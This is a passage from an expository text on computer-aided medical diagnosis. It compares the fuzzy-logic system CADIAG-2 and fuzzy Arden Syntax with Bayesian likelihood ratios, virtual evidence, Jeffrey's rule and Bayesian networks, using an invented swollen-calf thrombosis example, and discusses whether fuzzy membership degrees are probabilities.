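The program applies its rules one at a time, in any order, until no result changes. A larger result replaces a smaller one, and an exclusion replaces any result except a confirmation. If the rules both confirm and exclude the same disease, the program stops with an error message. The cause can be a wrong entry for the patient or a contradiction among the rules.

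CADIAG-2 then suggests further examinations that could confirm or exclude one of the possible diagnoses. Adlassnig intended a consultation to start with simple, cheap findings and continue in rounds. For the patient with the swollen calf, a rule might assign a strength of 1.00 to a vein that will not flatten under the ultrasound probe, and the program would then propose an ultrasound scan. CADIAG-2 also lists any abnormal findings that the diagnoses so far do not explain, since these may point to another disease.

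### The points score

"Possible" covers everything from 0.10 to 0.99, and many diseases can land in that range with the same degree. CADIAG-2 therefore has a separate score to rank them. For each finding that the patient has and that the rules link to the disease, the program adds a number of points:

- Points for one finding = 0.91 × strength of confirmation + 0.09 × frequency of occurrence.

Adlassnig chose these weights so that the strength counts about ten times as much as the frequency. Suppose, again with invented figures, that severe swelling occurs in half of thromboses and recent bed rest in a quarter. The swelling contributes 0.91 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.41 points and the bed rest 0.91 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.30 points. Thrombosis gets about 0.70 in total, with the second finding now adding to the score.

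Max-min composition and the points score can rank diseases differently. Suppose a rival diagnosis rests on one clear finding, with a strength and a frequency of 0.5. Max-min composition gives it 0.5, which ranks it above thrombosis at 0.4. The points score also gives it 0.50, but thrombosis now ranks higher at 0.70.

Because the score adds points, it can count the same evidence twice, which taking the maximum avoids. Two boxes for one swelling, for example, would earn points twice. Diseases with long lists of findings in the knowledge base can also collect more points than diseases with short ones. Adlassnig calls the score a heuristic, meaning a practical rule without a theory behind it, and that seems fair. The score isn't particularly fuzzy, and it resembles the Wells score, except that some findings earn more points than others.

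### Tests on patients

In the larger of two early tests that Adlassnig reported, the team ran CADIAG-2 on data from 169 patients of a rheumatological hospital, who had rheumatoid arthritis, Sjögren's disease, systemic lupus erythematosus, Reiter's disease or scleroderma. The program confirmed the consultant's diagnosis in 77.16% of cases. No whole number of patients out of 169 gives that percentage, so the team must have counted cases differently from patients. Most of the failures involved patients who had come only for a check on their drugs or who were in the early stages of the disease. For almost all of the early cases, the program at least listed a possible diagnosis.

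This is a respectable result, but the test was fairly easy. The consultant's diagnosis served as the truth, and the patients already had one of five diseases that the program covered. Such a test cannot show how often the program would diagnose lupus in somebody who does not have it.

The other test used 31 patients with diseases of the pancreas, and the program rarely confirmed a diagnosis. It confirmed pancreatic cancer twice, helped by an abnormal biopsy, a finding with a strength of 1.00. For the remaining cases the team relied on the points score. The clinical diagnosis had the most points in 50.0% of them, came second in 21.4%, and was not on the list in 10.8%. These percentages fit 28 patients, so they correspond to 14, 6 and 3 people. Nobody had checked the clinical diagnoses by examining tissue under a microscope.

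*Present State of the Medical Expert System CADIAG-2* (Adlassnig, Kolarz and Scheithauer, 1985) reports on 327 rheumatology cases. The program confirmed the clinical diagnosis in 223 of them (68.2%) and listed it as a hypothesis in another 42 (12.8%). In 43 of 47 pancreatic cases (91.5%), it either confirmed the clinical diagnosis or ranked it first or second by points. The pancreatic result is much better than in the earlier test, but the rules may have improved, the patients may have been easier to diagnose, or both.

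*A Prospective Evaluation of the Medical Consultation System CADIAG-II/RHEUMA* (2001) reported a harder test. The researchers ran the program for 54 patients during their first assessment at a rheumatology outpatient clinic and compared its list of suggested diagnoses with the diagnoses at discharge. Of the patients' 126 rheumatological diagnoses, 26 were outside the program's range of possible diagnoses. Of the other 100, it listed 94% somewhere, 82% in the first third of the list and 48% among the first five entries.

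The 94% figure leaves out the 26 diagnoses that the program did not cover. Of all 126, the program listed about 75% and put about 38% among the first five. About a third of the 100 diagnoses it covered were in the first third of the list but not among the first five, which is possible only if the list has more than fifteen entries. A list that long can remind a doctor what to consider, but it does little to identify the diagnosis.

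The evaluation gives three reasons for the weak ranking. Many of the patients were in an early stage, with conditions that nobody could yet identify clearly. The program covered far fewer diseases than rheumatology does. And rheumatic diseases rarely have a single decisive finding, so doctors usually diagnose them from combinations of unspecific findings. The last reason matters for max-min composition because the method keeps only the strongest single rule. It works best when one finding is decisive, as in gout with tophi, and worst when many weak findings must be combined.

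### Fuzzy criteria for rheumatoid arthritis

Fuzzy sets can also loosen an existing checklist. In 1987 the American Rheumatism Association issued criteria for classifying rheumatoid arthritis, which require at least four of seven findings. In the 1990s members of the CADIAG group turned these criteria into a fuzzy diagnostic tool. Its "definite" level matched the original criteria, several "possible" levels below it were for patients who nearly met them, and "superdefinite" levels above it were for patients who exceeded them.

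The group tested two fuzzy models and an ordinary version of the criteria on 292 cases from a hospital for rheumatic diseases. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative.

| Level | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 73.3–85.6% | 83.6–87.0% |
| Definite | 72.6% | 87.0% |
| Superdefinite | 39.0–63.7% | 90.4–95.2% |

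All three models gave identical results at the definite level, as the design intended, so the benefit of the fuzzy versions lies in the other levels. The percentages fit an even split of 146 patients with the disease and 146 without. If that was the split, the most sensitive "possible" level found 125 of the 146 patients with arthritis instead of 106, and it wrongly included at most 5 more of the others. This is a good trade-off for a doctor who is worried about missing early disease.

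Trading specificity for sensitivity may not need fuzzy sets. Requiring three findings instead of four would also raise sensitivity and lower specificity, and requiring five would do the opposite. Fuzzy degrees allow finer steps than counting does, and they account for patients who narrowly miss one criterion. Comparing the fuzzy levels with these changes in the count would show how much the finer steps help.

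### Fuzzy Arden Syntax

CADIAG-2's rules cover a few branches of medicine, but a programming language can make the same tools available to any hospital. Arden Syntax, maintained by the standards organisation HL7, is a language for clinical decision support. Its programs, called Medical Logic Modules, each hold the knowledge for a single decision. According to HL7's *Fuzzy Arden Syntax*, the main change in version 2.9 was support for fuzzy logic, which lets a module contain words such as "severe" from a clinical guideline. A programmer defines a fuzzy set by listing points on its curve, and the ramp for "severe swelling" would need only its two endpoints.

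When the condition of an "if" statement is true to degree 0.2, a program in this language follows both branches and gives each a weight called its applicability, which is 0.2 for "then" and 0.8 for "else". The programmer can keep both answers or combine them into a weighted average. In HL7's example, the answers are 1 and 3, so the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6.

A hypothetical module might set the deadline for the patient's ultrasound scan at 4 hours if the swelling is severe and 24 hours otherwise. If the swelling is severe to degree 0.6, the weighted average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 24 = 12 hours, and this deadline changes smoothly with the calf measurement. Averaging works for deadlines and drug doses, but not when one branch orders a scan and the other sends the patient home. The language does not average text, so a module with two written recommendations would return both, with their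 weights, and leave the choice to the clinician.

Arden Syntax also differs from CADIAG-2 in how it handles nested "if" statements. In an example from HL7, the outer condition is true to degree 0.2, and the innermost branches have applicabilities of 0.06 (0.2 × 0.3) and 0.14 (0.2 × 0.7). The program multiplies the degrees, where CADIAG-2 would take the minimum. The applicabilities of all the branches add up to 1, as the probabilities of alternatives do, even though they started as degrees of truth.

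HL7 (2023) published edition 3.0 of the standard for trial use in December 2023. The main addition is support for FHIR, HL7's format for exchanging health records. Hospitals don't necessarily use the features a standard includes, and Vetterlein and Zamansky observed in 2016 that diagnostic programs with graded reasoning were uncommon in routine care. One exception they named was MONI, a program at Vienna's General Hospital that looks for infections patients have caught in hospital.

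In MONI's intensive care version, experts created fuzzy sets for clinical findings but could use them in only one of the infection definitions, because the hospital's data recorded some of the findings only as yes or no. The program was still in use in 2024, when Hauptfeld, Rappelsberger and Adlassnig wrote in *Infection Control Through Clinical Pipelines Built with Arden Syntax MLM Building Blocks* that it needed clinical and technical revision.

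## How does Bayesian diagnosis treat a finding that comes in degrees?

For the patient with the swollen calf, CADIAG-2's method gave the same result for every difference above 2.2 cm, and the four days in bed added nothing. Bayesian diagnosis avoids both problems without degrees of membership, if someone has measured the calf. The 2.8 cm difference goes directly into the calculation, so nobody has to decide whether the swelling is severe. This is harder when the notes contain only the word "severe" and no measurement.

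### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not. A probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. In this form Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

- Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the finding is with the disease and without it. The formula comes from writing Bayes' theorem once for "disease" and once for "no disease", then dividing the first by the second. Both versions divide by the overall probability of the finding, so that term cancels.

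The Norwegian thrombosis patients provide a check. Their prior odds were 261 ÷ 1,051 = 0.248, and swelling of more than 3 cm had a likelihood ratio of 1.99. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 0.49, or a probability of 33%, which matches the figure from counting the patients directly.

A second finding multiplies the odds again, if it is independent of the first in a sense explained below. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Alan Turing called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". *Induction and Uncertainty Management Techniques Applied to Veterinary Medical Diagnosis* (McLeish, Pascoe and Taylor, 2013) used such weights to predict which horses with colic needed surgery. Checklists that add up points, like the Wells score, work in roughly the same way, with rounded weights.

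### The patient's calf in centimetres

All the figures in this example are invented. The prior probability of thrombosis is 0.20. The difference between the calves follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with a mean of 3 cm in patients with a thrombosis and 1 cm in those without one. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. Recent bed rest has a likelihood ratio of 1.6.

At 2.8 cm, the curve for patients with thrombosis has a height of 0.264 and the other curve has a height of 0.129. The likelihood ratio is the first height divided by the second, about 2.0. The calculation then runs:

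- Before any findings: odds 0.25, probability 0.20.
- After the calf measurement: 0.25 × 2.04 = 0.51, probability 0.34.
- After the bed rest: 0.51 × 1.6 = 0.81, probability 0.45.

The bed rest now matters, and so would more swelling. With these curves, each extra centimetre multiplies the odds of thrombosis by 2.4. The likelihood ratio is 1 at 2 cm, halfway between the two means, and a smaller difference counts against thrombosis. Under a fuzzy rule of the form "if the swelling is severe, suspect thrombosis", mild swelling cannot count against the diagnosis, because a low degree of severity only weakens the support for it.

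The calculation can also account for measurement error. Suppose the standard deviation of 1.5 cm describes the true differences, and the patient measured both calves at home with a typical error of 0.8 cm per reading. The error widens both curves to a standard deviation of about 1.9 cm, and the likelihood ratio at 2.8 cm falls from 2.0 to 1.6, so the same measured difference is weaker evidence.

### The same patient with a 3 cm cutoff

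Now suppose the program accepts only "calf swelling: present" or "absent", with 3 cm as the cutoff. Under the same curves, half of the patients with thrombosis reach 3 cm, and so do 9% of the others. "Present" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, and "absent" has a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.91 = 0.55. The table shows what happens to patients who have all had the same bed rest:

| Difference between calves | Likelihood ratio from the measurement | Probability of thrombosis | Likelihood ratio from the cutoff | Probability of thrombosis |
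|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 cm | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 2.0 cm | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 2.8 cm | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 3.0 cm | 2.4 | 0.49 | 5.5 | 0.69 |
| 4.0 cm | 5.9 | 0.70 | 5.5 | 0.69 |

With the 3 cm cutoff, the patient's swelling counts as evidence against a clot, and 2 mm more would raise the probability of a clot from 0.18 to 0.69. With the exact measurement, the same 2 mm raises it from 0.45 to 0.49. The cutoff causes the larger jump, although critics of probability sometimes cite jumps like this one. The likelihood ratio of 5.5 is correct for everyone at or above 3 cm as a group, including people with a difference of 6 cm, but it is wrong for a patient whose difference is known to be exactly 3.0 cm.

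Medical authors have long confused the likelihood ratio for an exact value with the ratio for a positive test, according to *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019). The paper's example is fasting blood sugar, which averages 89.7 mg/dL in healthy people and 99.7 in people with diabetes. A result of exactly 98 has a likelihood ratio of 2.68, while a result of 98 or more has a ratio of 12.0. If 10% of the people tested have diabetes, the first ratio raises the probability of diabetes to 0.23 and the second raises it to 0.57.

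*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* uses data from the exercise electrocardiogram, in which a dip in one part of the heart tracing is a sign of coronary heart disease. With a cutoff of 1 mm, the test is positive in 64.9% of people with significant disease and 14.8% of those without, a ratio of 4.4. Splitting the positive results into narrower bands gives ratios of about 2 for a dip of 1 to 1.5 mm, 11 for a dip of 2 to 2.5 mm and 39 for anything deeper. For most prior probabilities, the single cutoff loses about a third of the test's information.

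Cutoffs cause a further problem when clinicians disagree about where they lie. *Imprecise Meanings as a Cause of Uncertainty in Medical Knowledge-Based Systems* (Henkind, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, discusses pulsus paradoxus, an exaggerated fall in blood pressure when a patient breathes in. It is a sign of tamponade, in which fluid around the heart compresses it. Henkind found more than a dozen definitions of pulsus paradoxus in the literature. If a patient's pressure falls by 12 mm Hg, a physician who uses a cutoff of 10 enters the sign as present, and one who uses 13 enters it as absent. The same program then rates tamponade as likely for the first physician and not likely for the second.

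Henkind's simplest remedy is to ask for the number instead of the word, such as the volume of urine rather than whether the patient has "oliguria" (low urine output). A Bayesian program could then use a likelihood ratio for a reading of 12 mm Hg, and the physicians' definitions would no longer matter. Henkind also recommends fuzzy sets for words that rest on cutoffs. Neither remedy helps if two physicians measure different things, which can happen with pulsus paradoxus because some authors define it by a different pressure.

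### Where the curves come from

A cutoff requires only the share of patients with the disease who fall above it and the share of patients without the disease who do. An exact ratio requires the shape of both curves, and Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh warn that it is usually impossible to derive precisely without a large database. It is easy to derive in their example and in the calf example only because both assume normal curves.

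*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) reports on 1,295 patients whose family doctors suspected a thrombosis, 22% of whom had one. The mean difference between the calves was 3.2 cm in patients with a thrombosis and 2.1 cm in the others, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.6 cm. Normal curves with these values give a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.0 at 2.8 cm. On these figures, the patient's calf is no evidence either way, and the bed rest alone brings the probability to 0.29.

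The invented curves are therefore much too favourable. Most of these patients were in the study because they had a painful and swollen or red leg, so the ones without a clot had swollen calves too. Normal curves seem a fair approximation because they imply that a randomly chosen patient with thrombosis has a larger calf difference than a randomly chosen patient without it about 68% of the time, and Biesheuvel and colleagues measured 69%.

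The jump at the cutoff is smaller in real patients, but it remains. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* (van Zaane, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2012) gives a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.65 for a calf difference of more than 3 cm when a fifth of the patients have a thrombosis. The likelihood ratios are then 1.9 above the cutoff and 0.5 below it. For a patient with the same bed rest, the probability of thrombosis would be 0.17 at 2.8 cm and 0.43 just above 3 cm, while the curves fitted to real calf measurements give about 0.3 on both sides.

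Dividing a finding into bands is a compromise when there are too few data for curves. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. For the percentage of the tissue section occupied by follicles (round clusters of cells), the pathologist chooses a band such as 51–75%, 76–90% or over 90%, and each band has its own probability in each disease. The result can still jump at the edge of a band, but by less than at a single cutoff.

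### When the notes contain only the word

Suppose nobody measured the calf, and the clinician wrote only "severe swelling" in the notes. Bayes' theorem still applies, because the program can treat the clinician's entry as the finding. Although "severe" is vague, the clinician either wrote it or did not. The likelihood ratio is the share of patients with thrombosis for whom clinicians write "severe", divided by the same share among patients without thrombosis. If clinicians write it for 50% of the first group and 25% of the second, the ratio is 2. Warner's heart program treated its tick for severe cyanosis in this way.

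This works without a definition of "severe", and it works for pain, which can't be measured with a tape. But the ratio depends on how the clinicians who supplied the data used the word. If one clinician writes "severe" only for extremely swollen calves and another writes it for half of all patients, the word is stronger evidence from the first. A program that uses one ratio for both will give too much weight to the second clinician's notes.

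A program can instead represent the leg and the clinician separately. It assumes that there is a true grade, which here has to be something crisp, such as a difference of at least 3 cm. The disease affects the true grade, and the true grade affects what the clinician writes. Suppose that the clinician writes "severe" for 80% of the calves that reach 3 cm and for 20% of those that do not. With the invented curves:

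- Probability of the word with thrombosis: 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.50.
- Probability of the word without thrombosis: 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.91 × 0.2 = 0.25.

The likelihood ratio is about 2.0, whereas it would have been 5.5 if the program had accepted the note as true. The evidence of bed rest therefore raises the probability of thrombosis to 0.44 instead of 0.69.

### Virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule

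The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed this treatment in 1988 and called it virtual evidence. The program adds an imaginary finding that is definitely present and whose probability depends on the true grade. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, which here is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. This ratio measures how reliable the observation is, whatever else is known about the patient.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed a different rule in 1965. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) traces it to the example of an observation by candlelight, where the light is too poor for the observer to be sure. Jeffrey's rule starts from how probable each possibility is after the observation, and takes a weighted average:

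- New probability of the disease = (probability that the grade is severe × probability of the disease if it is) + (probability that it is not severe × probability of the disease if it is not).

The two rules can give very different answers for what sounds like the same evidence. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, imagines a disease that 1% of people have and a test that is positive in 90% of people with the disease and 5% of those without. Someone sees the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. The probability of the disease is then 12% under Jeffrey's rule and 3% under Pearl's.

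The two rules give different results because they treat "80% certain" differently. Only about 6% of people test positive. Pearl's rule combines the 80% with this low starting probability, which gives a 20% probability that the test was positive. Jeffrey's rule takes the 80% as the final probability, with the rarity of positive results already included. If Jeffrey's rule uses 20% instead of 80%, it gives 3%, the same as Pearl's rule.

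For the patient with the swollen calf, an 80% reliable note gives 0.44 under Pearl's rule. If the clinician is 80% sure, all things considered, that the difference was at least 3 cm, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.59. Which rule is right depends on how the clinician arrived at the 80%. If the clinician became more confident about the swelling because the patient had been in bed, the 80% already reflects the bed rest, and Pearl's rule would count it twice.

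Jeffrey's rule requires that the observation leave the probability of the disease given each grade unchanged, though it may change the probability of each grade (*Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence*, 2020). If the clinician also noticed that the leg was red and hot, this condition probably fails, because redness can point to a clot or to an infection whatever the size of the calf. Jacobs adds that the order of repeated updates can affect the result under Jeffrey's rule but not under Pearl's. For routine notes, Pearl's rule seems the safer default, because a hospital can check how reliable its clinicians' words are but can rarely reconstruct everything a clinician had in mind.

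Virtual evidence has become useful for programs that read clinical notes. In *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether a note describes symptoms such as breathlessness, and passed its probabilities to a Bayesian network as virtual evidence. In their example, the patient's other data give a symptom a probability of 0.3, the classifier gives it 0.8, and the combined probability is 0.63. Classifiers often learn during training how common a symptom is, so the 0.8 may already include some of the information the network adds. The researchers found that adding a component trained to weigh the two sources improved the match between probabilities and outcomes. Their 10,000 patient records were artificial, so performance on real notes may differ.

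Neither rule takes a degree of membership as its input. The patient's calf is "severely swollen" to degree 0.6, but the clinician has measured the difference as 2.8 cm and so knows, apart from measurement error, that it is less than 3 cm. Jeffrey's rule would give a plausible-looking 0.48 if the 0.6 were mistakenly entered as the probability that the difference is at least 3 cm.

### Findings that go together

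Multiplying 2.0 by 1.6 assumes that the swelling and the bed rest are conditionally independent, meaning that knowing whether a patient has been on bed rest gives no information about calf size, either among patients with thrombosis or among those without it. The two findings can still be correlated across all patients, because both are more common in patients with thrombosis.

The assumption fails most plainly when two findings describe the same thing. If the program counted this patient's swelling twice, the probability of thrombosis would rise from 0.45 to 0.62. The assumption can also fail less visibly, since a leg injury may both put someone in bed and make one calf swell, whether or not there is a clot. Suppose that among patients without thrombosis, those who stayed in bed have an average difference of 2 cm instead of 1 cm. For a patient who has been in bed, the likelihood ratio of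 a 2.8 cm difference is then only 1.14, and the probability of thrombosis is 0.31.

In real data, the assumption of conditional independence fails in some cases and nearly holds in others. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* reports on patients who had five tests for this bacterial infection. A model that assumed conditional independence predicted that 49 patients would be positive on all five, but 69 were. The assumption came closer to holding for two thrombosis tests in a study of 1,057 patients, which the information theory review describes. One test was a clinical index based on the history and examination, and the other was the D-dimer blood test. Overall, 18.0% of the patients had a thrombosis, compared with 4.5% of those with a low index and 5.2% of those with a negative D-dimer. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios predicts a rate of 1.2% for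 patients with both results, and the actual rate was 0.9%. For patients with a high index and a negative D-dimer, the predicted rate is 18% and the actual rate was 23%.

Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, reports that most researchers in medical AI considered such independence assumptions "absurd". In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher avoided them by estimating the probabilities of symptom combinations directly from the records of patients with acute abdominal pain. McLeish and colleagues, who had data on only 253 horses, let their program use just one of several overlapping groups of symptoms, such as "high pain" or "high pain and high temperature". The choice depended on the group's size, its weight of evidence and the likely error in that weight.

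### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependencies in a diagram, with a node for each disease, finding or background fact and an arrow from one node to another when the second depends directly on the first. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete description of a patient.

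For the injured patient, a simple network might have arrows from "leg injury" to "bed rest", from "bed rest" to "thrombosis", and from both "leg injury" and "thrombosis" to "calf swelling". If every node is yes or no, the network's tables need 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 numbers, while a table of every combination needs 15. A node for what the clinician wrote, which depends only on the swelling, adds 2 numbers to the network's tables, making 11, while the full table grows to 31. The swelling is weaker evidence of thrombosis when the patient is known to have a leg injury, because the injury already explains some of it.

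Pathfinder applies the method to more than 60 diseases and about 100 features that a pathologist can see under the microscope. Its first probabilistic version treated the features as independent given the disease. In a later version, the expert drew arrows between related features. For example, three kinds of abnormal cell found in Hodgkin's disease form a chain. The probability of the third depends on the second, and the probability of the second depends on the first, but once the second is known, the first adds no information about the third. The expert and Heckerman built the structure in about 40 hours. They also grouped diseases in which a feature was equally likely, which cut the number of probabilities the expert had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. The extra work made the diagnoses more accurate.

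Fourteen thousand probabilities are still a lot for one person to supply. Bayesian networks have not spread widely in hospitals, which Rabaey and colleagues attribute largely to the difficulty of handling medical data that consist mostly of free text.

### Is this calf severely swollen?

The patient's network can give the probability of a thrombosis, the probability that the true difference between the calves is at least 3 cm, and the probability that a given clinician will write "severe". None of these probabilities determines whether a calf 2.8 cm larger than the other is severely swollen. The node for the true grade only applies the 3 cm definition, and it would grade this calf as severely swollen if the network's designer had chosen 2.5 cm.

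McLeish and colleagues keep fuzzy sets alongside Bayes' theorem for this reason. They observe that a physician may call a temperature "sort of normal but also sort of high", and that this differs from giving "normal" a probability. A Bayesian can reasonably answer that the question doesn't matter when deciding on an ultrasound scan, because the likelihood ratio at 2.8 cm already includes all the evidence from the calf measurement.

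The closest equivalent in probability to a degree of membership in "severe" is the probability that a clinician will write that word. If 60% of clinicians would call a difference of 2.8 cm severe, then 0.6 is an ordinary probability about clinicians, and some researchers hold that a degree of membership of 0.6 means only that.

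## Is a degree of membership a probability?

In 1966, a year after the first paper on fuzzy sets, V. I. Loginov proposed reading a membership function as a conditional probability, as Zadeh recalls in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory* (2011). Others have revived the idea many times since. The disagreement over it has lasted partly because most work on fuzzy sets never explains what the degrees mean. Cattaneo, in *The Likelihood Interpretation of Fuzzy Data* (2016), argues that without an interpretation the membership functions are arbitrary and nothing justifies the rules people apply to them.

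The patient with the swollen calf has a 2.8 cm difference, which counts as "severe swelling" to degree 0.6. If the tape measurement is exact, there is no uncertainty about the size of the swelling. So if the 0.6 is a probability, it must be the probability of something that the measurement does not settle.

### Counting clinicians

The simplest proposal is that a membership degree of 0.6 means 60% of clinicians would call this calf severely swollen. Gaines (1978), in *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics*, describes the general method of asking every member of a population whether a statement is true and taking the share who say yes. A man 6 feet tall is "tall" to degree 0.5 if half the community would call him tall. Gaines contrasts this with an absurd reading, in which the man measures over 6 feet half the time.

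The clinicians may all judge by the difference between the calves and still vote differently because each has a different threshold. Ellen Hisdal, an early advocate of a probabilistic reading, held that a word like "young" is clear-cut for each person and becomes fuzzy only when we consider a group.

Any such reading has to answer an objection that Dubois and Prade raised against the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, who had claimed that the degree to which someone is "young" is just the probability of "young" given the person's age. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a paper from the late 1980s, Dubois and Prade (2013) reply that if "young" stands for an ordinary set of ages, a person of known age is either in the set or outside it, so the probability is 1 or 0. By the same argument, the probability that a calf with a 2.8 cm difference is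 severely swollen cannot be 0.6.

The voting reading avoids this objection by assigning the probability to a different event. After the measurement, we still don't know which clinician we will ask, and 0.6 is the probability that a randomly chosen clinician will say "severe". In 2004, Giulianella Coletti and Romano Scozzafava similarly interpreted a degree of membership as the conditional probability, given the measurement, that a person would claim that the word applies. A survey could estimate this probability, but the probability describes how clinicians use the word rather than the condition of the leg.

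### One probability for each measurement

Even if each degree is a probability, the membership curve is not a probability distribution over calf measurements. On the ramp, differences of 1, 2 and 3 cm have degrees of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and every difference from 4 cm upwards has a degree of 1. The degrees at whole centimetres from 1 to 8 cm add up to 6, but the probabilities of alternative measurements would have to add up to 1. The two probabilities at a single measurement do add up to 1. At 2.8 cm, for example, 60% of clinicians say "severe" and 40% do not.

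Getting from the word to a distribution over measurements takes a further piece of information, which is how common each measurement is. In an invented ward where every difference is a whole number of centimetres, Bayes' theorem works like this for a patient whose notes say "severe swelling":

| Difference between calves | Share of patients | Degree of "severe swelling" | Share × degree | Probability of this difference, given the word |
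|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cm | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 cm | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 4 cm | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The last column is the previous column divided by its total, 0.33. A difference of 4 cm fits the word best, but 3 cm is the most probable because twice as many patients have a difference of 3 cm.

"The next patient has severe swelling" is a fuzzy event, an event described by a vague term. In 1968 Zadeh defined the probability of such an event as the average degree of membership, weighted by the probability of each measurement, which here is the total of 0.33. If the degrees are shares of votes, this is the probability that a randomly chosen clinician will call the next patient's swelling severe. If they are something else, the average may not be the probability of anything. Cattaneo objects that Zadeh gave no interpretation of the degrees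 that would justify the definition.

Booker, Bement and colleagues (2002), in *Linking Probability Theory and Fuzzy Sets*, conclude that membership is a likelihood rather than a probability because the degrees do not add up to 1. A likelihood function compares how well different measurements would account for one observation, such as the word "severe" in the notes. Only the ratios matter, so halving every degree in the table would not change the last column.

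Votes and likelihoods therefore differ slightly. Suppose a fifth of clinicians never write "severe" because they prefer "marked". Then 80% use the word for a 4 cm difference and 48% use it for 2.8 cm. The share of votes for the patient's calf is 0.48, but the likelihood at 2.8 cm is still 0.6 times the likelihood at 4 cm. Cattaneo points out that most people who adopted this reading overlooked the distinction. Researchers usually scale membership curves to peak at 1, which hides the difference.

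In Booker and colleagues' method, an analyst starts with a personal probability that the case belongs to the set, then updates it using an expert's degree of membership as the likelihood. If the analyst gives "this calf is severely swollen" a probability of 0.3 and the expert's degree is 0.6, the weights are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "severe" and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for "not severe". The analyst's new probability is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39.

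It is hard to say what that 0.39 is a probability of. Booker and colleagues suppose that someone with perfect knowledge could classify every case exactly, and that the analyst has only part of that knowledge. Nozer Singpurwalla and Jane Booker kept this assumption when they developed the argument in 2004. If they are right, a 2.8 cm difference either is or isn't severe, so there must be a cutoff.

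### An uncertain cutoff

Suppose that "severe" always means "at least so many centimetres", and that the cutoff is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 4 cm. The patient's calf is severely swollen if the cutoff is 2.8 cm or less, which has probability 1.8 ÷ 3 = 0.6. The same calculation for other measurements gives the whole ramp. A set whose boundary varies by chance is called a random set, and a measurement's degree of membership is the probability that the set contains it.

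Dubois and Prade accept this as an account of vagueness. They adopt Cheeseman's definition of vagueness as uncertainty about meaning and argue that it leads directly to fuzzy sets. Nguyen, Wang and Wu (2004), in *On Probabilistic Methods in Fuzzy Theory*, show that the construction works for every membership curve. The construction draws a number between 0 and 1 at random and collects all measurements whose degree of membership is at least that number. If the number is 0.5, the set for "severe swelling" consists of all differences of 2.5 cm or more. The chance that a measurement is in the set equals its degree of membership.

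The random set cannot be recovered from the curve without a further assumption. For example, clinicians in two invented clinics use the word "moderate" differently. In clinic A, half use it for differences from 2 to 3 cm, and the other half use it only for 2.5 cm. In clinic B, half use it from 2 to 2.5 cm and half from 2.5 to 3 cm. Both clinics have the same curve, with a degree of 1 at 2.5 cm and 0.5 elsewhere from 2 to 3 cm. But in clinic A, everyone who accepts 2 cm also accepts 3 cm, while in clinic B nobody accepts both. The curve shows only what proportion of clinicians accept each measurement, not which clinicians they are.

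In *Fuzzy Set Theory c Probability Theory?*, a reply to Singpurwalla and Booker, Maris (2005) goes further and treats fuzzy sets as a missing-data problem, in which each case could be classified exactly if an unobserved quantity were known. For the calf, this quantity could be a random number between 0 and 1, with the calf counting as severely swollen if the number is 0.6 or less. The mathematics is sound, and it answers Maris's question of whether fuzzy set theory is a different formal system from probability theory. But it leaves open what 0.6 means for a patient, since the unobserved number need not correspond to anything in the leg or in the clinician's mind.

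On Timothy Williamson's view, epistemicism, "severe" has one true cutoff, which nobody can find. That cutoff could be the missing quantity, and the 0.6 would then be a degree of belief that it is at or below 2.8 cm. The arithmetic is the same as for the random set, but with a random set the cutoff can differ between clinicians or from day to day, and none of these cutoffs need be the true one.

Epistemicism is appealing because it leaves ordinary logic alone, so the calf either is severely swollen or is not. But people find it hard to believe that anything could make the boundary 2.74 cm instead of 2.75. Williamson answers that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, in a way too complicated to trace. A slight change in usage would move the boundary, so someone who correctly classified a case near it would have been right by luck, not knowledge. This argument is better at explaining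 why nobody knows the cutoff than why there is one.

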